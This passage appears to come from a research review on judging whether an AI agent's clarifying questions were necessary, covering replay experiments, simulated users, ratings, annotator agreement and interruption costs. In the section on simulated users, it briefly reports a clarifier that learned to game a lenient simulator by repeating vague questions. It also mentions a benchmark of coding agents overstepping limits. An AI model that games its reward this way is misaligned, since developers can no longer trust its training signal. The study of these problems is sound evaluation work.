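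Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) spread the runs over many decisions in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*. Their agents search and read documents rather than question users, but the method could be adapted to questions. A predictor first estimates how much each action helped. The researchers then pick some actions at random, restore the session to the point just before each one, and run it once with the original action and once with an alternative. The same fixed version of the agent finishes both runs.

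When Meng and colleagues replay an action, they divide the predictor's error by the chance of picking that action and add the result to the prediction. Suppose the predictor gives an action a benefit of 0.1, the true benefit is 1, and the researchers replay one such action in four. The replayed action gets a score of 0.1 + (1 − 0.1)/0.25 = 3.7, and the other three stay at 0.1. None of the four scores is right by itself, but their average is 1. In an artificial environment where the researchers could calculate the true benefits, this correction reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067. The corrected scores are useful for training on thousands of decisions, but a developer shouldn't use a single score to decide whether a particular question was necessary.

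The result also depends on which alternative the question is compared with. The archive question looks essential if the agent would otherwise have deleted the duplicates, but it may look pointless if the alternative was opening the policy folder. Meng and colleagues choose the alternative using only what came before the action, because choosing it afterwards can make a bad decision look good. To find the alternative to a clarification request, the developer could disable the agent's question tool and have it continue from the same point. The label also depends on which agent does the runs, as LHAW's classes do.

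All of this works only if the developer can restore the session. That is straightforward with a copy of a database, but not if the agent has already emailed the customers.

### Choosing the users to average over

Most of these experiments used simulated users that knew the right answer or the user's true goal, and the quality of the simulation affected the results. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with two smaller simulators and checked eight ambiguous cases by hand. The larger one's replies fitted the user's intent in all eight cases. The smaller one's reply did so in only one, and in another case it named a fiscal year when the user meant the first two quarters. A model trained with the smaller simulator asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries, probably because good questions often got useless replies.

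Deng and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their original simulator revealed more of the goal whenever the clarifier asked something like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", so the clarifier learned to repeat such questions. For training, they switched to a stricter simulator that answers vague questions with "No, that's all."

In ordinary use, nobody has written down the correct answer. The user's reply shows what that user wanted, but a developer assigning a foresight label has to consider the other users who might have sent the same request.

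Suppose the developer finds 100 similar requests in the logs, and 80 of those users wanted their duplicates archived while 20 wanted them deleted. The developer can replay the session for both kinds of user, with and without an answer, repeating each run enough times to average out the randomness. The developer then weights the time saved by the answer by how common each group is, which gives the average used in the foresight standard. If a wrong guess takes an hour to fix, the average is 12 minutes, as in the earlier calculation, so the three-minute question is necessary even when this particular user says "archive".

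The weights should come from real users where possible. A language model that invents plausible users may well produce an even split between those who want to delete and those who want to archive, and an even split would make almost any question look necessary.

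## Letting the user decide: ratings, replies and product logs

Averaging over similar users requires facts that logs seldom contain, such as how much trouble a wrong guess would have caused each user. The user is the obvious person to ask because they know what they wanted, how bad a mistake would have been and how annoying it was to stop and answer, while any other judge has to guess at least one of these.

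In *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* (2020), researchers working on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa argued that users know best whether they got the experience they wanted, and that companies can collect far more feedback from users than labels from annotators.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) also gives evidence that users notice things a language model judge misses. In the study, models revised unsatisfactory answers with or without the user's feedback. In real conversations, using the feedback increased the share of problems fixed by 16% to 27%. But the judge often failed to recognize the answer that had fixed the problem and favoured changes of style instead.

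### One question, two users

Suppose a sales manager and a privacy officer each tell an agent to clean up a customer table, and it asks both whether to archive or delete the duplicates. The sales manager always archives, keeps nightly backups, and gets the question during a client meeting. The privacy officer often has to erase records for legal reasons, and keeping one by mistake means two hours of paperwork.

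| | Sales manager | Privacy officer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that archiving is wrong (p) | 2% | 40% |
| Loss if it is wrong (L) | 20 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Burden of asking (c) | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Average loss without asking (pL) | 0.4 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Label | Avoidable | Necessary |

The labels differ even if both users answer "archive". But if the agent can't tell the two apart and meets them equally often, it should ask both, because archiving without asking would lose 24 minutes on average and asking takes 4. The agent can therefore have been right to ask the sales manager even if the question wasted the manager's time. This no longer applies once the agent has a record of the manager's earlier choices, because it could have looked up the answer.

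Some users like questions more than others. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants adapt to people, includes one type of user who prefers that the assistant state its assumptions and accepts questions only when the ambiguity or the stakes are high. Another type enjoys two or three quick questions in a row. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), one simulated user dislikes questions, and the agent loses reward for asking any, while another wants at least three. Such preferences are a good reason to change c, but they shouldn't settle the label alone, because a user who hates questions still loses the records if the agent wrongly deletes them.

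Ratings also depend on the user's expertise. In *Do Images Clarify?* (2025), Siro, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues had 36 people answer clarifying questions about search topics and rate each question. Text-only questions received an average usefulness rating of 4.7 out of 5 from people new to a topic and 3.5 from those who knew it best, although few participants were new to their topics. But the experienced programmers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) preferred collaborating with coding agents to handing work over completely. An expert may be bored by a question about facts and still want the agent to ask about a design decision.

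A user's verdict can also depend on the agent's earlier questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues showed web searchers a series of good, middling and poor questions. People were more likely to engage with a poor question if the one before it had been better. A user may therefore ignore even a good question if the agent's previous one wasted their time.

### Ratings and measured benefit

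A rating given right after the question records the user's reaction while the interruption is fresh, but it also reflects the question's wording, the user's mood and how generously they rate. In Siro's study, differences between participants accounted for about 40% of the variation in ratings of clarity and satisfaction. A developer can partly correct for this by comparing each rating with the same user's average, but that takes several ratings per user, and each request for a rating is another interruption.

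A rating after the task covers the finished work as well as the question, so it can reflect unrelated things. It is also open to outcome bias. If the agent archives the duplicates correctly but then gets the addresses wrong, the user may give the whole session a low score.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how questions affect satisfaction and behavior. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got the recommendations without questions. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For instance, someone who chose to install the lock themselves might get a plan that respected this choice but needed a part that took two weeks to arrive, when the lock had to be installed within one.

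| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Recommendations that users wanted changed to suit their taste | 19% | 11% |

The last row shows that recommendations suited people better when the assistant had asked about their preferences. But people also checked less and accepted more mistakes. Among those who answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation with a mistake about something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was about something else. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question about a matter can make it feel settled. A user who has just chosen "archive" might likewise fail to notice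 that the agent has merged two different customers with the same name.

The participants rated the questions' usefulness at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have missed the problem. The experiment can't show whether questions reduce mistakes overall, because the researchers planted the same number of mistakes in both groups.

Google researchers found that people also liked being asked questions when they had more at stake. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health concerns with two assistants, one of which the team had trained to ask for context. People found that assistant more helpful and its answers better tailored to them. In earlier interviews, participants valued such questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. These are all impressions, and they don't establish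 that the information was more accurate. The assistant that asked questions also displayed its best answer so far beside the conversation, which probably made the questions less of a burden.

Users can also prefer a kind of question that helps them less. In Siro's study, 61% of participants preferred questions accompanied by images. But answers from people who saw no images produced better results in a text-based search engine, with the top result scoring 0.185 for relevance, compared with 0.079 for answers from people who saw images. People who saw images tended to refer to them in their answers, and the search engine couldn't interpret those references.

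Zou and colleagues found weaker evidence of the reverse. Searchers who saw at least two poor questions in a session were less satisfied than those who saw none (2.97 against 3.33 out of 5), yet found more correct pages (2.61 against 1.86). The difference in correct pages was not statistically significant, and it may have little to do with the questions. Each new search brought up another question, so only people who kept searching could see two, and people who search more tend to find more.

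### Replies, silence and corrections

Most users never rate a question, so developers look for evidence in what users do.

A user's reply shows whether they confirmed the agent's default, corrected it or left the choice to the agent. "Either is fine" suggests that little was at stake, and "as I said at the start" suggests that the agent missed something. But users sometimes pick whatever the agent recommends, and sometimes they are wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people answered a system's questions to find a particular product, and 12% to 17% of their answers contradicted the product's description. A wrong answer can change the result for the worse, and a judge who only checks whether the result changed would then call the question necessary.

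Web searchers can skip a question and go straight to the results, and researchers have used engagement as a stand-in for a question's quality, according to the survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022). In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, people clicked on about a quarter of the poor questions and about two thirds of both the middling and the good ones, so click rates could be used to identify poor questions but not to tell good ones from middling ones. For a search about Bellevue in Washington, a poor question was about a hospital in New York, a middling one asked whether the user meant Bellevue in Nebraska, and a good one asked which Bellevue they meant.

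Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023), in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, found that engagement with such questions also depends on the quality of the search results and how difficult the task seems. With an agent, the user may simply be away. If the agent waits 15 minutes and then carries on, the log shows an unanswered question whether the user disliked it or never saw it.

Comparing users who engage with a question to those who don't is risky because people choose whether to engage, and those who do may have had different needs from the start. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) reports 16.6% less dissatisfaction in search sessions where users interacted with a question than across the search engine as a whole, but the researchers warn that the comparison is not fully representative.

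**Leaving the task after a question** can be a sign of irritation or of success. Most people in the product experiment stopped when they reached the product they wanted, while some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Participants answered 11 to 21 questions on average, so a long series of questions does not always drive people away. A user who closes the session after the archive question may have been annoyed, or may have decided to handle the duplicates by hand.

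**Whether the user corrects the result later.** If a user writes "I wanted those archived", the agent probably should have asked. But the user may have changed their mind, or the agent may have asked and then misapplied the answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled feedback in 109 real chatbot conversations and found that users' later messages often contained complaints or corrections but rarely praise. Users will therefore usually say nothing when a good question is followed by good work. They will also say nothing about a mistake they fail to notice, and Zheng's results suggest that asking a question can make such mistakes easier to miss.

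Liu and colleagues also tried using the content of complaints to improve a model. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones, and they concluded that such feedback is noisy. The 2026 study of user feedback argues instead that common evaluation methods hide much of the feedback's value. Both findings could hold, since a user can correct exactly what was wrong with the work without showing whether the agent should have asked.

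### Alexa and the option already ranked first

*Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2021), from Amazon's Alexa team, uses a simple rule to label questions from logs. A question was unnecessary if the user chose the option the system had already ranked first. In the paper's example, a user asks for a 15-minute timer and the speech recognizer can't distinguish 15 from 50. If the system ranks 15 first, it asks "15 minutes, right?", the user says yes, and the question counts as unnecessary. If it ranks 50 first, the user corrects it and the question counts as necessary.

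This is the hindsight standard, so every confirmation counts as waste. The user gave the same reply both times, but the label depends on which of the two candidates happened to rank first.

In the team's data, about 17% of requests where the recognizer was uncertain between similar-sounding words needed a question by their measure. If the system asked about 100 such requests, 83 of the questions would count as unnecessary under the rule. Suppose answering takes 3 seconds and a wrong timer ruins a dinner that took 10 minutes to make. Going ahead without asking then loses 102 seconds on average, so all 100 questions are worthwhile. If the mistake instead turns on the wrong lamp, which takes 5 seconds to fix, the average loss is under a second and none of the questions is worthwhile, including the 17 that count as necessary under the rule.

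The rule is less harmful for a voice assistant than it would be for an agent working on a database. In the example, Alexa finishes by announcing "15 minutes, starting now". If it had skipped the question and announced 50 minutes, an attentive user could have corrected it about as easily as they could have answered "no" to the question. If a database agent wrongly deletes a customer record, the mistake may be much harder to fix.

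Kim and colleagues suggested this rule for logs that already contain clarifying questions, but they assumed their own data contained none, so they labeled it differently. They took requests that the system had found ambiguous and used another model to predict whether the user was satisfied, based on the request, Alexa's response and what the user said next. If the user seemed dissatisfied, they labeled the request as one where Alexa should have asked. Otherwise they treated a question as unnecessary, following the rule's reasoning that there is no need to ask when the system's first choice is good enough.

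This gave the team about 60 million labelled requests without human annotators. The labels also covered cases where Alexa should have asked a question but didn't, which a review of only the questions it asked would miss. Only about 23% of the ambiguous requests needed a question, so asking every time scored about 37% on the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The team's best model scored 81% higher, or about 67%.

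The labels also have weaknesses. A user may be dissatisfied because a music service lacks the song they wanted, which no question would fix. And because the labels came from sessions without questions, they contain no information about how much a question would have bothered the user.

Even so, the method can support the foresight standard. The model that decides whether to ask uses only information Alexa had beforehand, so a developer could use its output as an estimate of p, the probability that the question is needed, and compare that with c divided by L. Asking only when p is above 50% would be a mistake, since the threshold for the original customer table was 5%.

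### When the user knew the answer all along

Users usually know the answer to an agent's question before the agent asks it, so they can't judge the question without that knowledge, as an annotator who hasn't seen the reply can. A sales manager who always archives duplicates may find "archive or delete?" a foolish question, because the manager wrote the request and has never had to read it without knowing what it meant.

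The participants in Siro's study were in a similar position, because the researchers told them what to look for. For example, someone told to find an A-line wedding dress might be asked what style of dress they wanted. People who knew a topic well gave lower ratings, perhaps partly because the answers seemed obvious to them. They may also have needed less help, and the study can't separate these explanations.

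Users are therefore poorly placed to estimate p, but this affects their knowledge of L and c much less. Instead of asking "Was this question necessary?", a developer could ask for things the user is better able to report:

- How long did it take you to answer and get back to what you were doing?
- What would you have had to do if the agent had chosen the other option?
- Had you already given the agent this information, or told it to decide for itself?
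- Would a note afterwards have been enough?

The developer still has to estimate p from similar requests, but can now average L and c over the users the agent could not have told apart.

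## Using outside annotators and model judges, and keeping their disagreements

Outside annotators who haven't seen the user's reply can estimate the chance that the agent's default was wrong (p) more fairly than the user can. But they know less than the user about the loss from a mistake (L) and the burden of asking (c). They also often disagree with one another, so the developer should measure how often they agree before relying on their labels.

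### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases where two annotators chose the same label. This can make them look more reliable than they are, because two people labelling at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

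Kappa is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label.

He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, had two of the authors label 80 user queries as ambiguous or clear. Twenty of the queries were ambiguous, 40 were plainly clear, and 20 looked ambiguous but the earlier conversation settled them. In one of these hard clear cases, a user asks when the services of "this division" are available, having already said that they work in the Northeast division. The two authors disagreed on four queries, all of them hard clear cases. This table fits their figures:

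| | Second annotator: ambiguous | Second annotator: clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: ambiguous | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| First annotator: clear | 0 | 56 | 56 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The two annotators agreed on 76 of the 80 queries, or 95%. The first labeled 30% of the queries "ambiguous" and the second 25%, so by chance they would both choose "ambiguous" in 7.5% of cases (30% × 25%) and "clear" in 52.5% (70% × 75%). Chance agreement is therefore 60%, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.875, the figure He and colleagues report.

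Most of this agreement comes from the 60 easier queries. On the 20 hard ones, the annotators agreed 80% of the time. But in this table the second annotator called all 20 clear and the first called 16 of them clear, so chance would also produce 80% agreement, and kappa is zero. Twenty queries are too few to prove much, but a developer should still calculate agreement on hard cases separately, because adding enough easy ones can raise the overall figure to almost any level.

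Kappa can also be misleadingly low when one label is rare. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but a version of kappa for several annotators was 0.14. The same could happen with an agent that rarely asks a pointless question. Suppose two annotators each label five of its 100 questions avoidable, with only one in common. They agree on 92 questions, yet kappa is about 0.16. It is best to report both percent agreement and kappa, along with how often each annotator used each label.

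### What annotators agree on

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, recruited ten Unix experts and grouped them into five pairs. Each pair read 100 posts from technical help forums. For each post, the experts picked the best of ten possible clarifying questions and marked any others that would be acceptable.

The two experts agreed less on which question was best (kappa 0.15) than on whether a question was acceptable (0.58). Kappa rose to 0.87 when one expert's best question only had to be acceptable to the other. Many posts had several good questions, and for about 85% of posts both experts accepted more than two of the ten.

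An annotator should therefore judge whether the agent's question was reasonable, not whether it was the one they would have asked. Otherwise, someone who would have asked about backups first might mark down a good question about archiving. But a reasonable question may still be unnecessary, and Rao and Daumé didn't ask their experts whether someone could have solved the problem without asking it.

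Newer studies have found similar gaps. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026), two model raters had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.878 on which of two questions went further beyond the stated request, but only 0.556 on which was better to ask next. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) studied questions that encourage users to explore a topic, rather than clarification requests. People and a model judge agreed 92% of the time on whether a question was of this kind. But when people voted on whether such questions were useful and not a burden, 36 of 93 cases ended without a clear verdict.

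Annotators agree more easily on a narrow definition because it leaves out the harder parts of the decision. He et al. call a query ambiguous if it has no clear interpretation or several valid ones. In one of their examples, the assistant has suggested two credit cards and the user asks about the rewards of "this credit card". If both cards had the same rewards, the query would still be ambiguous, but the assistant would have no reason to ask which card the user meant. Conversely, "Delete the duplicates" is clear, but an agent that finds the only copy of an invoice among them should probably check with the user. So a kappa of 0.875 on ambiguity is not evidence that annotators would agree on necessity.

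Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *ConvAI3*, came closer to measuring necessity. Their dataset, ClariQ, scores each search request from 1 to 4 for how much it needs a clarifying question. "Tell me about defender", for instance, could refer to a car, an arcade game or security software. According to Arabzadeh, Seifikar and Clarke (2022), in *Unsupervised Question Clarity Prediction Through Retrieved Item Coherency*, two annotators scored each request and a third decided when they disagreed.

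Arabzadeh and colleagues then converted the scores into yes/no labels, with 1 and 2 meaning that no question was needed. This discards useful information, since annotators who chose 2 and 3 now seem to disagree and those who chose 1 and 2 seem to agree completely, though each pair was only one point apart. Annotators also scored the request alone, without considering what an agent would do if it didn't ask, what files it had, or how much harm a mistake would do.

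In *ECLAIR* (Murzaku, Liu and colleagues, 2025), annotators also read the chat history. Three annotators decided whether each of 100 hard queries from users of an Adobe business assistant needed a clarifying question. If they disagreed, a fourth voted, and a fifth broke any tie. Every query that reached the fifth annotator therefore ended 3 to 2, but its final label looks the same as that of a query on which the first three agreed.

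High agreement can also come from a shared bias. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), two reviewers saw how the decisions in each pair had turned out before saying which was better. They agreed on 73 of the 74 pairs where both gave a verdict (kappa 0.973), but this agreement can't show whether knowing the outcomes swayed them both.

### People differ in when they ask

Annotators might fall back on whether they would have asked the question themselves, but people vary a great deal in when they ask. In *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, Testoni and Fernández (2024) analysed a game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and another tries to recreate it. They looked at opening instructions that left out something the second player needed to know.

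In 2,274 of these instructions, the first player mentioned an object without giving its size. The second player replied with a clarifying question 23% of the time, and only 27% of those questions were about size, so players asked for the missing size about 6% of the time. In 240 instructions, the location was missing, and players asked for it about 24% of the time. Testoni and Fernández suggest that some players are more cautious than others, and that some guess or hope the information will come later.

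They concluded that human questions are a poor guide for teaching a model when to ask. Instead, they had a drawing model ask when its own uncertainty was high, and it recreated the scenes better than a version trained on the players' decisions.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compares people with language models in 100 dialogues from a Minecraft-based building game. One player could see the target structure and told the other, the builder, where to put the blocks. Builders often asked about the task, such as what colour the blocks should be, but rarely about unclear references. In 16 cases where a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to more than one thing in the game world, no builder asked what it meant. Llama 3.3 asked a relevant question in five of those cases.

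Builders often placed the blocks first and then asked "like that?", which works much like stating an assumption. That makes sense when a block is easy to remove, although one builder guessed wrong and had to redo the work. The models also had a reason to ask more, since their instructions required them to include a question if anything was potentially unclear. An annotator who goes by what people normally do would call the question about the red end avoidable, while one who goes by the wording might call it necessary.

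### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether disagreement between annotators is noise that more care would remove, as developers often assume. It used two datasets in which several people had compared pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

The researchers then examined samples of these disagreements, which often had more than one cause. Differences in answer length contributed to 38% of cases in the first dataset and 44% in the second, and underspecified requests contributed to 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the answers, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently, contributed to only 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreement reflected people's preferences. These percentages may differ for clarification requests, but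 it is still worth finding out why annotators disagree before discarding the minority's labels.

Some disagreements about the archive question would come from errors. If an annotator calls the question necessary because they missed the word "archive" in the user's request, someone can point to the word and correct the label.

Annotators may also read the request differently. One might think "clean up the customer table" obviously includes deleting duplicates, while another thinks it only means moving them elsewhere. If careful readers disagree about what the request means, the user may have meant either, so their disagreement is some evidence that the agent needed to ask.

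The other causes are different estimates of p, different views on whose decision it was, and different tolerance for interruptions. Suppose five annotators read the customer-table session and all agree that a wrong default would lose 60 minutes:

| Annotator | Chance that the default is wrong (p) | Average loss without asking (pL) | Burden of asking (c) | Must the user decide? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
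| A | 20% | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | No | Necessary |
| B | 10% | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | No | Necessary |
| C | 2% | 1.2 minutes | 3 minutes | Yes | Necessary |
| D | 2% | 1.2 minutes | 3 minutes | No | Avoidable |
| E | 10% | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | No | Avoidable |

A and D disagree about p. B and E gave the same p, but E thinks an interruption is much more disruptive than B does. C and D gave identical numbers, but C believes the decision belongs to the user no matter how predictable it is. The labels alone show the 3-to-2 split but not the reasons for it.

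### What to do with a 3-to-2 split

A **majority vote** labels the question necessary. It is quick, and it limits the effect of one careless annotator. But the result depends heavily on who is on the panel. If the developer had hired only three of these five people, three of the ten possible panels would have included both D and E and called the question avoidable.

In **adjudication**, another person reads the annotators' reasons and settles the label. Aliannejadi's team used a third annotator this way for ClariQ, and Trinh and colleagues did the same when they checked the model that matches questions to gaps in HiL-Bench. Suppose the written definition lets the agent decide how to tidy the table and sets c at 3 minutes. C then loses the reason for calling the question necessary and changes the label to avoidable, while E changes from avoidable to necessary. The vote is still 3 to 2, but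 the remaining disagreement is entirely about p. The adjudicator can look up what users wanted in similar cases. Without such records, the adjudicator's label would also be a guess.

Keeping the distribution means storing a result such as "60% necessary", so that a split verdict stays distinct from a unanimous one. This figure is the share of annotators who called the question necessary, and it can differ widely from p. Five annotators who each put p at only 6% and c at 3 minutes would all call the question necessary, so the figure would be 100%.

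Zhang and colleagues used the full range of annotators' ratings to train reward models, which predict how highly people will rate an answer. Their model predicted an average score and how widely opinions would vary around it, while a standard model predicts only a single score. On one dataset, it identified the preferred answer about as accurately as the standard model (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better at identifying pairs of answers that divided people, scoring 0.615 against 0.458 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The result is modest, but a developer could use a similar model to find the questions that need more annotators.

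**Asking for p, L and c separately** keeps the most information. The five estimates of p average 8.8%, which gives an average loss of 5.3 minutes without asking. That is slightly more than the average c of 4.4 minutes, so the question was narrowly necessary. If the developer later measures the interruption at 7 minutes, the label changes to avoidable without anyone rereading the session. The developer would have to settle C's objection separately, because averaging can't determine whether the user has a right to decide.

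This method takes longer, and annotators may choose a label first and then pick numbers to justify it. Comparing their estimates of p with what users chose in similar sessions would show whether the estimates are accurate.

Different kinds of disagreement need different methods. An adjudicator can correct errors and apply the definition, and averaging suits estimates of p. Differences in tolerance for interruptions are worth keeping, because users differ in the same way.

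### How well model judges match people

Model judges are much cheaper than a panel of five, and researchers often check them against human labels, but the checks cover quite different decisions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) had a judge recognize whether an agent had held back from acting, and *AmbiSteer* (2026) had one recognize whether a reply to a question about an image asked for clarification. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) tested a judge that assessed the quality of clarification questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), a judge and two people compared pairs of requests to a user, and the people could not see the replies or outcomes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compared a simulated user's satisfaction with that of human annotators.

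| What the model had to decide | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Did the agent hold back? (*AgentAbstain*) | 98% |
| Which request to the user was better justified? (*Ask Less, Ask Better*) | 90% |
| Did the reply ask for clarification? (*AmbiSteer*) | 89–91% |
| Was the clarification question a good one? (*Clarify or Answer*) | 84% |
| Was the result satisfactory? (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*) | 81% |
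| Did the query need a question? (Murzaku and colleagues) | 68% |

The last row is the closest to a label of whether a question was necessary. Its kappa of about 0.35 comes from the precision and recall that Murzaku and colleagues report for ECLAIR, their system for deciding when to ask. Those figures imply that the annotators wanted a question for 74 of the 100 queries, and that ECLAIR asked one for 47 of these and 5 of the others. The queries were hard and the system is from 2025, so a current model might do better. The team also favoured precision over recall to spare users unnecessary questions, so ECLAIR missed many queries where the annotators wanted one.

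The 90% figure for comparing requests is more encouraging, especially as the two people agreed only 87.5% of the time. But the researchers say it supports only comparative scores, not estimates of how much a request burdens the user. A judge may correctly rank a question about deleting records as better justified than one about fonts without establishing whether either is worth three minutes of the user's time.

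A high overall agreement rate can also hide the cases a developer most needs to find. In the satisfaction comparison, people rejected the result in 15 of 89 episodes, and the simulated user accepted 7 of those 15. The two agreed 81% of the time, but kappa works out to about 0.37.

Zhang and colleagues found that model judges can be biased against asking for clarification. When a request was underspecified, a judge gave replies that asked for clarification an average of 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for replies that covered several interpretations. In a separate test, a judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs of replies people disagreed about and 73% of the pairs they agreed on, so a model picking a winner doesn't mean people would agree with it. These judges are now old, but developers should still check newer ones for the same problems.

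Training on difficult examples may help. He et al. fine-tuned small models on about 3,500 labelled queries, and the best classified 96.6% of the test queries correctly. Larger models given only written instructions tended to ask too much or too little. When the researchers left out clear queries that were hard to classify from the training data, accuracy on borderline queries fell sharply. But they labelled queries for ambiguity, and a model that judges whether a question was necessary would need examples that also differ in what the agent could look up and how much a mistake would matter.

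When testing such a judge, a developer should include questions that the annotators disagreed about. A case that split them 3 to 2 has no single correct label to match, but the judge's estimates of p, L and c should at least fall within the range of the annotators' estimates.

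## Putting a price on the interruption

Annotators B and E gave the archive question opposite labels because B put the burden of asking (c) at 3 minutes and E put it at 10. Neither had measured it, and the 3 minutes in the customer-table example was also an assumption. A developer can estimate c better by splitting it into four parts: the time the user takes to read and answer, the time they take to return to what they were doing, their annoyance, and any delay while the agent waits for them.

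Suppose the parts look like this for the customer table, in minutes:

| Part of c | Question arrives mid-task | Question arrives at a natural break |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and answering | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Getting back to other work | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Annoyance, converted to minutes | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agent's waiting time | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Answering time is the easiest part to measure because the product can record when the user opened the question and when they replied. The other parts are harder to measure, and people often get the second one badly wrong.

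### Getting back to work

According to UC Irvine's summary of a *Forbes* article, people need over 23 minutes to "fully regain focus" after an interruption. The figure comes from Gloria Mark, a researcher at the university, but it doesn't measure the time people need to regain focus.

*The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008) describes a study in which observers followed 36 office workers for about three days each and timed everything they did. People returned to 82% of interrupted projects the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, and worked on about two other projects in between. The 23 minutes is therefore the whole time away from a project, including the interruption and whatever came after it. About 44% of the interruptions were people switching tasks by choice. Mark told Gallup that picking up the old work again takes effort too, but the 23 minutes doesn't measure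 that effort.

The mistake could change many labels. If a wrong default loses 60 minutes, using 23 minutes for c raises the threshold for asking from 5% to 38%. The archive question would then count as avoidable, because the chance that the default is wrong is 20%.

Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) measured the effect of interruptions more directly in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*. They had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a personnel manager and answer three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes. The questions concerned either personnel, like the emails, or something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

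| Average | No interruptions | Same subject | Different subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, excluding interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People finished the emails faster when the supervisor interrupted them, and they made no more errors. Mark and colleagues suggest that participants sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose. A developer who measured only completion time would conclude that interruptions save time, although the participants were more stressed and frustrated.

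Other studies conflict with some of these findings. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports longer task times and no effect on stress. Mark and colleagues found that questions on the same subject were just as disruptive as unrelated ones, but in *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000), people took longer to deal with irrelevant messages and to resume work afterwards. The 2 minutes in the table above is therefore a guess, and developers should replace it with their own measurements.

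### Annoyance and timing

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether people mind an interruption less at a natural break. They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. Then 16 students edited documents, summarized videos and searched for publications. During some tasks, a news item filled the screen and the student had to choose a headline for it. The news item appeared between two steps, in the middle of one, or at a random time.

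Students were 56% more annoyed by interruptions at the worst moments than at the best. (Elsewhere the paper calls the 56% a reduction from the worst moments, which would be a larger difference.) They also rated the program as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moments. Timing had no clear effect on how quickly they returned to their task. But Adamczyk and Bailey measured only how long students took to bring the old window back, to the nearest second, so they could have missed a slower return to concentration.

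A developer needs a common unit to add annoyance ratings to minutes. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), used money, asking people what they would pay to avoid an interruption. They filmed two Microsoft employees at work for five hours each. The employees watched the recordings, marked when an interruption would have been very, moderately or slightly costly, and could give each level a dollar value. Horvitz and Apacible then trained a model to predict the level from computer activity, calendar entries, and what a camera and microphone picked up.

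The expected cost is the average of the dollar values, weighted by the probability of each level. Suppose a user would pay $6 to avoid a question when very busy, $2 when moderately busy and $0.50 otherwise, and the model gives these levels probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The expected cost is $1.20 + $1.00 + $0.15 = $2.35. If the user values their time at $1 a minute, this equals about 2.4 minutes of their time. The amount probably already covers both the annoyance and the time to get back to work, so adding either separately would count it twice.

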